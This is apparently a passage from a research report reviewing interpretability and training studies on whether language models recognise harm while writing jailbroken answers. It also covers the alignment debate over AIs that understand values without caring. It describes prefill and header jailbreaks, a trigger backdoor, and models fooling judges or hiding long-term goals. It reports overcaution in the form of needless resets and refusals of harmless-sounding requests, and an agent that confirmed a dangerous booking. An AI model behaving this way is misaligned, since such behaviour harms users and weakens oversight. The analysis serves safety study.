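*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that readings at the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues computed their harm direction, can also depend on whether the request ends in punctuation. But Zhao and colleagues' other results make a purely superficial signal less likely. The harmless requests that models wrongly refused probably contained alarming words, yet their activations were closer to those of other harmless requests. The harm direction also changed a model's answer about whether a cake recipe could cause harm, which a direction that tracked only punctuation should not do. The matched pairs in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice* address the problem more directly by keeping the wording similar while changing the intention.

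### The missing comparison with recovery training

Nobody seems to have compared harm and refusal directions in the same model before and after recovery training. The closest studies looked at other kinds of training. Zhao and colleagues compared the directions before and after fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply, and *HARC* did the same for its own coupling method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares the refusal mechanisms that different post-training methods produce, and *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracks harm directions across 39 training checkpoints of one model.

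The comparison would be cheap, since Llama-2-7B-Chat is available to download and recovery training is short. Researchers would measure both signals 25, 100 and 500 tokens into harmful answers, then steer along the harm direction at each depth and count the refusals. The four explanations predict different changes:

| Explanation | Harm signal in the answer | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
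| **Latent recognition** | Present before training, and little changed by it | Already makes refusal more likely before training |
| **New link** | Present before training, and little changed by it | Makes refusal more likely only after training |
| **New recognition** | Absent or weak before training, and stronger afterwards | Makes refusal more likely only after training, once the signal exists |
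| **Habit** | No particular prediction | Little effect, before or after training |

The harmful and harmless answers used to compute the direction would have to match in style and follow the same kinds of request, or the signal could reflect the wording or the request rather than the harm in the answer. The researchers would also need to recompute the direction after training, because training can rotate it without weakening the information it carries. Applying the old direction to the new model could then make recognition seem to have disappeared when the model still represents harm along a different direction.

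## What models represent before safety training

Most of the models in these experiments had already been through safety training, so base models are needed to test whether recognition of harm exists before it. The rewinding experiments showed that some base models can already use information about harm when software prompts them for a verdict. It is less clear whether they register harm unprompted, and whether anything in them connects harm to stopping.

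### Harm and refusal in base models

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for harm directions in three versions of small Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models: a base model, an assistant model and a copy of the assistant with its refusal direction removed. Each harm direction came from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On average, the directions ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 97.5% of the time, and scores for the three versions within a family differed by at most 2.9 points.

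The base model's harm direction usually worked in the assistant too. In three model families, it scored at most one point below the assistant's own direction. Gemma-3 was the exception. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the base direction flagged 17.5% of harmful ones, compared with 75.1% for the assistant's own. Harm was still easy to detect in Gemma's assistant, so later training seems to have rotated the direction that represents harm rather than created the signal.

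These results show only that harm can be read from the models' activations. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from the requests and tested harmless ones that sound alarming, which rules out some shortcuts. But the method used the highest value of each activation across the request, so a single telling word could have a large effect. In the assistant models, using the last token of the formatted prompt instead gave a direction about 73° from the original one.

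That last-token method is close to how researchers usually find a refusal direction. When Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied such a method to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction turned out to have little effect on Meta's assistant version:

| Source of the direction | Harmless requests the assistant refuses when it is added | Harmful requests the assistant refuses when it is removed |
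|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |
| Base model after supervised fine-tuning only | 98% | 36% |
| The assistant itself | 100% | 1% |

By contrast, a direction separating true from false statements worked almost equally well whichever version of the model it came from. Later training apparently kept the base model's representation of truth but created much of the mechanism for refusal.

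Some of the link between harm and refusal exists before safety training. The base Llama model refused 21% of the harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Pre-training text includes people declining requests, and probably some chatbot conversations, so a base model could learn a weak link between harm and refusal from that text alone. These refusals came at the start of an answer, so they do not show that the base model could stop partway through one.

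### When the signal appears

A harm signal found in a finished base model might reflect the model's vocabulary more than anything it has learned about harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum report, examines this by following Olmo 3 7B from random weights to the finished assistant. At each of 39 checkpoints, the researchers computed directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations.

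Even near random initialisation, the directions scored about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with random weights can't have learned what harm is, but the harmful and harmless requests used different words, and different words still produce different activations in such a model.

When another language model reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, even with random weights, so some superficial cue must have survived the rewording. The cleanest test used Wang and colleagues' edited requests, which replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure. On these, the untrained model's score was near chance and rose more steadily with training. These results are much better evidence that pre-training builds a signal for harm than the high scores on the original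 requests are.

The researchers also added directions from different checkpoints to the finished assistant, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Adding the earliest directions mostly made it produce nonsense. Small amounts of directions from about step 100,000 of pre-training onward changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way. Directions taken after assistant training had a much larger effect at similar strengths. So refusal in the finished model responds to a direction that existed before safety training, although this doesn't show that the base model would have used it to refuse.

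In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace also report that the finished model's harm direction already worked on checkpoints from about step 80,000. The forum automatically rejected that draft under its rule against AI-written text, not because of its measurements. The checkpoint test used the original wording, so shared vocabulary may explain part of the result.

The different kinds of harm never merged into one direction. Privacy violations, and to a lesser extent hate speech, stayed further from the general harm direction than violence did, though both moved somewhat closer during supervised fine-tuning. Recovery training may therefore protect less well against some kinds of harm than others if it connects stopping to a general harm direction.

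Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, controlled for vocabulary more carefully, but studied moral judgments about ordinary conduct rather than harmful requests. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two mild words. In one pair, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her younger brother in one sentence and to "humiliate" him in the other. Other pairs change the target of an action, its consequence or the role of a person in it.

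A probe was trained on three of these four constructions and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. On the finished OLMo-2 1B base model, it reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that only counted words. The probe must therefore have used something about how the words combine.

This ability to generalise appeared early. Accuracy on the unseen construction rose from 55% with random weights to 78% at step 5,000, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. By then the model had been trained on roughly 19 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 2.2 trillion used for the finished model. Strongly loaded words such as "betrayed" were already easy to separate from neutral ones by step 1,000.

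So a model can develop a distinction between right and wrong conduct, readable from its activations, just by learning to predict text. That counts against the strongest version of the new-recognition hypothesis, in which a few hundred recovery examples must supply the whole concept. But none of these studies measured a base model's activations partway through its own harmful answer. A model might represent the cruelty of a short sentence but not the danger of step 7 in a long technical procedure.

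### An old direction with a new effect

An experiment on reasoning comes closer to showing how training could give an existing representation a new role. Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought to try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which backtracks often, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek made it from.

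The reasoning model first worked through 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models over this same text and recorded their activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they computed

$$v=\bar h_{\text{before backtracking}}-\bar h_{\text{all reasoning}}$$

The first average covers a window roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracks, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and the second covers all the reasoning. Directions from the window before backtracking had a stronger effect than directions from the point of backtracking, so they probably capture something that leads up to it.

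Finally, the researchers added each direction to each model while it was writing and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the direction | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| **Reasoning model** | No backtracking | Much more backtracking, by a similar amount |

Reasoning training can't have created the whole representation, since a direction from the base model makes the reasoning model backtrack. But strengthening that direction never made the base model backtrack, which would be surprising if the base model already had a working mechanism that only needed a stronger signal. The simplest explanation is that training connected an existing representation to a new action. The new-link hypothesis is the same explanation applied to harm.

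The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they overlap heavily but are not identical. Reasoning training may have changed the representation as well as how the model responds to it.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would produce the same effect. The backtracking direction worked much better than random noise, the model's average activation, an amplified copy of its current activation, or directions for other reasoning steps. Noise alone still made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, so some of its readiness to backtrack may be a response to disturbance in general. The base model's direction did not directly raise the output scores of "wait" or "but", so later layers of the reasoning model must turn it into backtracking.

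It is not known what the direction represents. It was present through much of the reasoning, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals combine to trigger the behaviour. The direction could track doubt, the end of a step or some other feature of the text, so we can't conclude that the base model recognised its mistakes and ignored them. Counting "wait" and "hmm" might also miss cases where the base model backtracked using other words.

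The experiment covers only one pair of models and does not test harm. DeepSeek's training was also far more extensive than a few hundred recovery examples, so we can infer little from the result about how little training such a link needs. The parallel with refusal is incomplete, because the base Llama did refuse more when Du and colleagues added its refusal direction. Later training seems to have rebuilt and strengthened a weak link to refusal at the start of an answer, rather than created the first one.

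The same design would work for recovery training. Researchers could record a base model's activations on the text just before a recovery-trained model breaks off, then add the resulting direction to the base model, the safety-trained model and the recovery-trained model. The earliest training stage at which the added direction makes the model stop writing would be the one that created the link between the direction and stopping.

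### Labelling harm early or late

If models begin to distinguish harm during pre-training, labelling harmful text at that stage might make the distinction more useful. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* by training 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used classifiers to rate the pre-training text for safety and scattered a special warning token through the harmful passages, at 5% of positions. The token never appeared in safe text.

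The model thus learned to predict the warning token when text was harmful. While it writes an answer, software can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to be followed by the warning token. Xhonneux and colleagues' red-flag tokens work on a similar principle, but were added by fine-tuning finished models.

The timing of the warning tokens seemed to matter a great deal once the models had been fine-tuned on harmless school mathematics problems. Attacks then succeeded about 8% of the time against the model that saw the tokens throughout pre-training, and about 30% of the time against a model that first saw them during instruction tuning, the later stage in which a base model learns to act as an assistant. Before the mathematics training, ordinary safety training had brought attack success close to zero for the study's main models, with or without safety pre-training.

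The comparison probably overstates the effect of the tokens' timing. Maini and colleagues describe the late-label model as having had standard pre-training, while the 8% figure matches their full method, which also changed the pre-training text in other ways. Those changes had a large effect of their own, again measured after the mathematics training:

| Pre-training data, without warning tokens | Attack success |
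|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of why things are harmful | 20.0% |

The model given labels early also saw far more of them. We can't attribute the gap between 8% and 30% to timing alone without a comparison that holds the number of labels and the other data constant.

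In the second row, removing harmful text from pre-training made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it. The result fits the idea that safety training relies on the model having learned to recognise harm during pre-training, though the difference is only five points.

The rise in harmful answers shows that safe behaviour was lost, but the recognition behind it may have survived, so the 30% figure does not establish that recognition added late is shallow. In Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning quickly undid Gemma's recovery training, but a probe could still easily detect harm. The fine-tuning had therefore removed the response to harm that was added late. For the models with warning tokens, researchers could test whether recognition survived by measuring whether the models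 still predict the token in harmful text after the mathematics training.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, varied the timing more systematically. The researchers introduced the safety data at the start of a 600-billion-token training run, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model was trained only on safe text.

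The best time to start the safety data depended on how the software chose the model's words. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models started the safety data after 20% or 60% of pre-training, and the least safe never received it. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. When the software used the warning token to discard risky continuations, starting at the beginning of pre-training worked best.

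Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that had the safety data from the start, though the effect was small without warning tokens and clearer with them. These models were not the safest when left to write normally. They did best when outside software acted on the signal for them, which is what we would expect if making harm easier for a probe to detect does not by itself make a model more likely to avoid it.

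Sam and colleagues suggest that models may learn shallow rules from very early safety data, before they have learned enough about language and the world, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it in total. Since more data did not consistently make the models safer, quantity alone can't explain the pattern.

### Safety that later training covers up

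Further training can also make a model less safe without erasing what made it safe. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that this happens in reasoning models such as R1-Distill. Their first evidence came from changing the prompt. One prompting method cut the share of harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill from 29% to 1% on one test set and from 33% to 17% on another, but its accuracy on school mathematics also dropped from 88% to 77%.

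Li and colleagues then scored each part of the network by the size of its weights and the strength of its inputs, to find the parts most involved in reasoning. They removed those that scored highly on reasoning problems but not on a set of safety examples. The models gave far fewer harmful answers afterwards, while removing a random 20% had little effect. The researchers conclude that heavily activated reasoning abilities mask a safety mechanism that is still there.

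Removing those parts damages the model, so they used the pruned version only as a guide. Their method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x)-h_i^{\text{pruned}}(x,s)\big\rVert$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $h_i$ is the trained model's activation at layer $i$, and $h_i^{\text{pruned}}$ is the pruned model's activation when it also receives a reminder $s$ not to write anything harmful. A second loss keeps the activations on reasoning problems close to the original ones. The training includes no examples of refusals, so the model can't learn to be safe by imitating them.

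In four reasoning models, 300 SafeReAct updates reduced harmful answers on one test set from 23–45% to at most 1% and lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by no more than two points. Fine-tuning on more than 50,000 examples with safe written reasoning left 7–27% of answers harmful and lowered accuracy on one of the mathematics tests by 13 to 25 points. SafeReAct also cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model, so the effect isn't limited to reasoning training.

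This is good evidence that a little training can bring out safe behaviour that a model already had in some form, but weaker evidence about whether the model already recognised harm. A prompt that reminds the model to be safe, or shows it how to refuse, might lead it to make a new judgment. The researchers also chose how much to remove by checking safety on one of their two main test sets, and drew their safety examples from the other. And a low rate of harmful answers could reflect incoherent replies as well as deliberate refusals.

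It is also not certain which safety mechanism SafeReAct reactivates. Li and colleagues call it the model's original one, but they also note that the R1-Distill models did not start from safety-trained models. Ward and colleagues likewise describe the 8-billion-parameter version as a fine-tuned base Llama. Its hidden safety would then have to come from pre-training or from the answers by DeepSeek's larger R1 that it learned to imitate. Of the four reasoning models, only OpenThinker-7B started from a safety-trained model, a version of Qwen. SafeReAct worked about equally well on all four, which suggests that a small intervention can make a model safe even if it has not been through ordinary safety training.

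## What this means for the claim that AI can understand values without caring

People who worry about advanced AI have long argued that a machine could understand what humans value and still not act on it. Their slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", comes from the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. A language model that can identify bomb instructions as harmful but keeps writing them looks like an example of this. Whether it is one depends on what we count as caring and what the argument was originally about.

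### Where the claim comes from

An earlier version of this idea appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The user also wanted her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, but didn't ask for any of that. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it contains an entire human morality.

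The device in this story understands nothing, so the story can't by itself show a gap between understanding and caring. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about how complicated the thing we would have to make an AI want is. He says he never meant it to predict that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would find human values hard to understand.

A year later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* put more weight on the problem of getting a concept across to a machine. Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic motivation. Yudkowsky objected that many different categories fit any set of training photos, including some that would count a microscopic smiley face as a smile.

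The essay illustrates this with a possibly invented story about a neural network that researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and the network learned to recognise cloudy weather instead. The habit explanation of recovery training raises the same worry, because the model may have learned to respond to the harmful request, much as the network responded to the clouds.

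In 2023, people began to dispute whether language models had weakened this case. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes an AI that merely understands human values from a function that people can consult about how good an outcome is. Barnett argues that MIRI's writers had expected such a function to be hard to build, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to being one. People could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible judgement. He claims that one part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, but not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

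Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that predicting human approval had always looked like the easy part. He argued that getting something into an AI's preferences is a different problem, and that better prediction brings us no closer to solving it. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim that Barnett had explicitly disavowed in the post.

*Magical Categories* gives Barnett's historical claim some support, since it calls the real problem one of communication. But it ends with an AI that has learned the concept of a smile perfectly and wires human faces into permanent smiles, so Yudkowsky evidently didn't think a well-learned concept would be enough.

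Barnett also points out that Bensinger's genie pursues its programmers' written goal too literally and doesn't care what they meant. A model that finishes a list of bomb instructions is a poor match for that genie, because it isn't skilfully pursuing a badly written goal. Recovery training bears on a looser version of the claim, that a system can recognise what humans value without this affecting what it does.

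Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, warns that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same good behaviour today but very different behaviour once the AI has far more options.

### An argument from recovery training

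The following argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any of these writers.

1. While it wrote a harmful answer, the model recognised that the text was harmful.
2. Recognising this did not stop it.
3. If the model had cared about avoiding harm, recognising the harm would have stopped it.
4. So the model recognised harm without caring about it.

There is good evidence that models recognise harm when it is blatant and someone asks them about it, as when Gemma judged its prefilled answers. But the argument depends on models recognising harm while they write, without being asked, and the evidence for that is weaker. *HARC* measured a harm signal only near the start of jailbroken answers, and in other experiments the signal faded as the model wrote.

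The models carried on in most cases, but recognising harm may still have made them slightly more likely to stop. Some reasoning models occasionally recovered from their own unsafe reasoning before any recovery training, and strengthening a harm direction in another model made it refuse more often.

The argument depends most on its least supported claim, that caring would have stopped the model. A newsreader can care about accuracy and still read a false sentence off the screen, because reading aloud leaves little time to judge each line. Language models also fail to act on problems they recognise when no harm is involved, such as errors in their own sums or the budget conflicts in *SEAM*. If that means the models don't care about sums or budgets either, then "doesn't care" describes a general weakness in using information and tells us little about values in particular.

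If failing to stop at token 40 shows that the original Llama didn't care about harm, then stopping there after about 160 updates might seem to show that it had come to care. A pessimist can consistently reject this inference by treating stopping as necessary for caring but not sufficient. The pessimist then needs to explain what would count as evidence of caring. One commenter on Barnett's post raises this problem for people who are sure that current methods don't make AIs care, asking how they know and what it would mean for the claim to be true or false.

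Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the book's argument shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, makes a related complaint. He says people worried about alignment often treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. Likewise, anyone who learns something from the model's failure at token 40 should also learn something from its success there after a few minutes of recovery training.

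In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik accepts that current language models care about human preferences and about their guardrails, but thinks the difficulty was always to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. Such an AI would not also care about competing things such as accurate prediction, would generalise correctly, and would hold up under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik suggests a standard that could be applied in practice, and would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks without extra filters on their input or output.

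By that standard, recovery training is modest progress. It made the models themselves harder to jailbreak, but the protection weakened as an answer got longer. The best results came from software outside the model, which Kovarik's test excludes.

### Why a model might not use what it recognises

Even if the model did recognise the harm, indifference is only one explanation for its carrying on. The harm signal may never have reached the decision about what to write next. Or it may have reached the decision and lost to a stronger pull towards continuing the text. These look almost the same from outside, but a simple model separates them:

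$$\log\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{continue})}=w\,s-m$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the harm signal, $w$ is how much that signal counts in the decision, and $m$ is the pull towards continuing. The numbers below are invented, with $s=1$ for harmful text and $s=0$ for harmless text.

| | $w$ | $m$ | Stops after harmful text | Stops after harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal never reaches the decision** | 0 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
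| **Signal counts, but the pull outweighs it** | 3 | 10 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| **Repair: signal counts for more** | 13 | 10 | 95% | 1 in 22,000 |
| **Repair: pull to continue removed** | 3 | 0 | 95% | 50% |

Before the repair, a test on a few hundred harmful answers would probably find no stops in either case. But when the pull to continue merely outweighs the signal, the model is still 20 times as likely to stop if its answer is harmful. Although this aversion prevents little harm, calling the model indifferent would be misleading.

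Both repairs score 95% on a test made up only of harmful answers, but only one makes harm matter more to the model. The other removes the pull, which makes the model readier to stop whether or not there is harm, and it stops half the time when nothing is wrong. This may partly describe the reset-trained Llama, which made many needless resets. If caring means anything in this setting, it is closer to a large $w$ than to a small $m$.

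Experiments on real models support both explanations. Gemma 2's refusal features stayed almost inactive until software reinserted the assistant header, which suggests that a signal had not been reaching the decision. Some reasoning models refused once researchers switched off a few attention heads, which suggests that something had been suppressing a tendency to refuse. Kovarik's remark about prediction accuracy also fits an aversion outweighed by another preference, if we count the pull towards consistent text as a preference.

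According to the book's website, we shouldn't expect weak caring to be real caring with a low weight that further training could raise. Giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight, because the values it picks up may be distorted. In the equation, $s$ might track alarming wording, in which case raising $w$ would strengthen the wrong response. Xue, Qi and colleagues saw something like this when recovery training made Llama-2 refuse more requests that only sounded harmful.

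Another explanation is that ordinary safety training never covered positions partway through a harmful response. This would explain how the gap arose, and it is compatible with a harm signal that never reaches the output or is outweighed. It makes indifference a less natural description, since the same model would have refused the same request at the start of its response. A pessimist can accept all of this and reply that it shows understanding without caring, because the model avoids harm only where training happened to reach.

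A language model may also contain no single agent that could care or fail to care. Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) is a dialogue about this between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir compares a language model to a captured alien whom a director forces to act in a play. The alien can learn every line of an obedient character without becoming obedient. Simplicia answers that the comparison starts with a creature that already had its own goals, while nothing in the mathematics of language models requires one. A reader similarly objected that the metaphor assumes an "agentic homunculus" inside GPT-4, with goals distinct from those of the characters it simulates.

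If there is no hidden actress behind the assistant character, a harmful prefill replaces that character, who would refuse, with a writer who has already reached step 3 of a harmful answer. The assistant header names the assistant again, and refusals come back. That would explain why a message containing only the word "assistant" worked so well on Claude Sonnet 4.

But safety training also taught models to refuse at the header, which explains the same result without reference to characters. One could test these explanations by inserting a header in the usual format that names a different speaker, such as a chemistry lecturer. Refusals should mostly persist if they depend on the format, but become much rarer if they depend on the assistant character.

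Davis's sequel, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, asks whether the mechanism matters. Simplicia says that for safety, it doesn't matter whether an actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. Doomimir replies that Simplicia is imagining a tendency to behave correctly without any mechanism that produces the behaviour. Recovery training is a good example for Doomimir, because a model that judges only the request can pass the same tests as one that judges its own answer.

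### What optimists and pessimists can make of a cheap repair

Suppose that recovery training did connect recognising harm to stopping. An optimist can then argue that if developers can make a model act on its understanding of harm with a few hundred examples, a model that understands harm but doesn't care about it has a minor, correctable defect.

This report's application to recovery training is its own, but the more general idea comes from existing work. Carlsmith points out that pre-training on human text gives AIs concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. Having these concepts early makes it more likely that they end up structuring an AI's motives, though Carlsmith acknowledges, referring to the genie, that an AI can have them without being motivated by them.

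Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which shaped humans for genetic success and left them wanting other things. Carlsmith replies that humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have tied their motives to it. Studies of base models support the view that language models differ from humans in this respect, since a distinction between right and wrong conduct appeared very early in pre-training.

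The best reply to the optimist seems to come from a commenter on Barnett's post, who argues that the better a model's picture of the world, the less information it takes to specify anything in it. Human values become easier to specify, but so do all the wrong targets that would look equally good in training, including long-term goals that a model would protect by behaving well during training. The difficulty of specifying human values relative to these wrong targets is what matters, and it may not improve at all.

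If a few hundred examples can also teach a model to help whenever an arbitrary trigger appears, as in Qi and colleagues' backdoor, then the fact that recovery takes little training is weak evidence of a special link between understanding harm and avoiding it. An optimist would want the cooking control to show that learning to stop at harm takes much less training than learning to stop at cooking, even in a base model.

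A pessimist can argue that a little training can also remove behaviour that took little training to add. This argument, too, is an inference from the experiments. It has some force, because harmless fine-tuning quickly undid most of Gemma's recovery training, and developers routinely fine-tune models without meaning to make them less safe.

But the amount of training needed to add a disposition is less closely tied to the amount needed to remove it than the slogan suggests. *HARC* used far more training to couple harm and refusal than the recovery examples needed, and training on a small harmful data set still undid the coupling. A disposition that is easy to remove may still have been a motive, because retraining changes the model from outside and might remove a real motive just as easily. This fragility is a separate problem from indifference, though it matters a great deal to anyone who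 releases a model's weights.

The pessimist's other reply is that a trained tendency to break off bomb instructions is not a preference about how the world should go. This matters because, according to the book's website, people will flourish in a world reshaped by a superintelligence only if their flourishing is part of the outcome it most prefers. The website does not apply this premise to recovery training.

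Carlsmith accepts much of this but disputes how much it matters. On Carlsmith's view, developers need AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as deceiving people or seizing power, not AIs that share human goals for the distant future. The motivation to behave this way applies to actions more than to outcomes. It could work strangely inside the model and still be good enough, just as an image classifier can be useful without drawing every boundary where a person would. A learned disposition to stop on recognising harm is at least the right type of motivation for this approach.

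An AI's rejection of harmful options would have to be far more dependable than recovery training has made it. If an AI rejects 95% of dangerous options and meets 100 of them independently, it has a 99.4% chance of taking at least one. If it rejects 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. Carlsmith also concedes that an AI with long-term aims of its own might look for the nearest harmful option that its scruples don't cover, and says that relying on alien motives in smarter-than-human AIs is extremely dangerous.

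### A refusal policy and human values

The discussion so far has treated "harm" as a stand-in for what humans value, which is a generous assumption. The recovery-trained models learned to avoid a set of requests and answers that developers, annotators or a classifier had marked as unacceptable. Companies decide what is unacceptable partly for legal and commercial reasons, and two companies can disagree about the same request. A model might represent a company's policy very accurately without representing why anyone would want it.

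A refusal is also unusually easy to get right. In these experiments refusing was always safe, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect safety score. Yudkowsky's burning building example has no equivalent safe response, because doing nothing leaves the mother inside. Rescuing her well requires weighing her life against her injuries, her fear and the risk to others, and a list of forbidden answers doesn't specify how to weigh them.

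OLMo-3-7B may show this difference inside a model, because its refusals seemed to depend on a narrow harm signal. If that result holds up, strengthening the link between that signal and stopping would leave most of the model's understanding of morality as unconnected to stopping as before. Llama-3.1-8B did not show the same pattern, so this may vary between models.

Even if a model fully understands ordinary morality, that might not be what we most want it to value. One commenter on Barnett's post argues that we would most want a powerful AI to value concepts like corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and low impact. The commenter expects training text to lack these concepts because they play little part in everyday human life. Another reader answered that people do write about such things, and that "make sure you keep doing what these people say" is much of what corrigibility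 means. Recovery training supports neither view, because it concerns a much simpler concept.

### Stopping a text and choosing a plan

The genie was also supposed to be an agent that pursues goals in the world, but most of the models here only wrote text. Davis's dialogue opens with GPT-4 agreeing to let a user shut it down. A commenter objected that the user had only typed a sentence about shutting it down and had not tried to do it. In the dialogue, Simplicia suggests connecting the model's output to a command line, so that agreeing to shut down would actually switch it off.

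When the harm consists of text, it ends when the model stops writing. But an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun. It may also stop one course of action and reach the same result by another. A recovery-trained model has learned what to write after "Step 1: Gather phosphorus", but that doesn't tell us whether an agent built on it would avoid plans that require gathering phosphorus.

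Barnett's consultable function is also less reassuring when text may be optimised to fool the model being consulted. Barnett's position, in a summary Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, is that a short piece of code can now query GPT about what is good. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues did this on a small scale by having Gemma judge its own answers, which worked very well on text that nobody had optimised to deceive the judge. In Davis's dialogue, Doomimir objects that a powerful planner would search for plans that fool whichever model does the judging. Jailbreaks that hide a request in computer code are already a crude version of this, and they often got past one such self-check.

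*SEAM* comes closest to testing the genie claim because its models acted as agents. One DeepSeek model wrote that the hot tub was too warm for a pregnant guest, Mei Lin, and confirmed the booking anyway. Recovery training on such agents would be more informative than another experiment with bomb instructions, especially if the task offered a second route to the same harm. Suppose the agent learned to abandon the booking page when it noticed the conflict, but could still arrange the same session by emailing the spa. An agent that had only learned to abandon the page might send the email, while one that was avoiding the danger to Mei Lin would look for a cooler pool or ask her colleague what to do.
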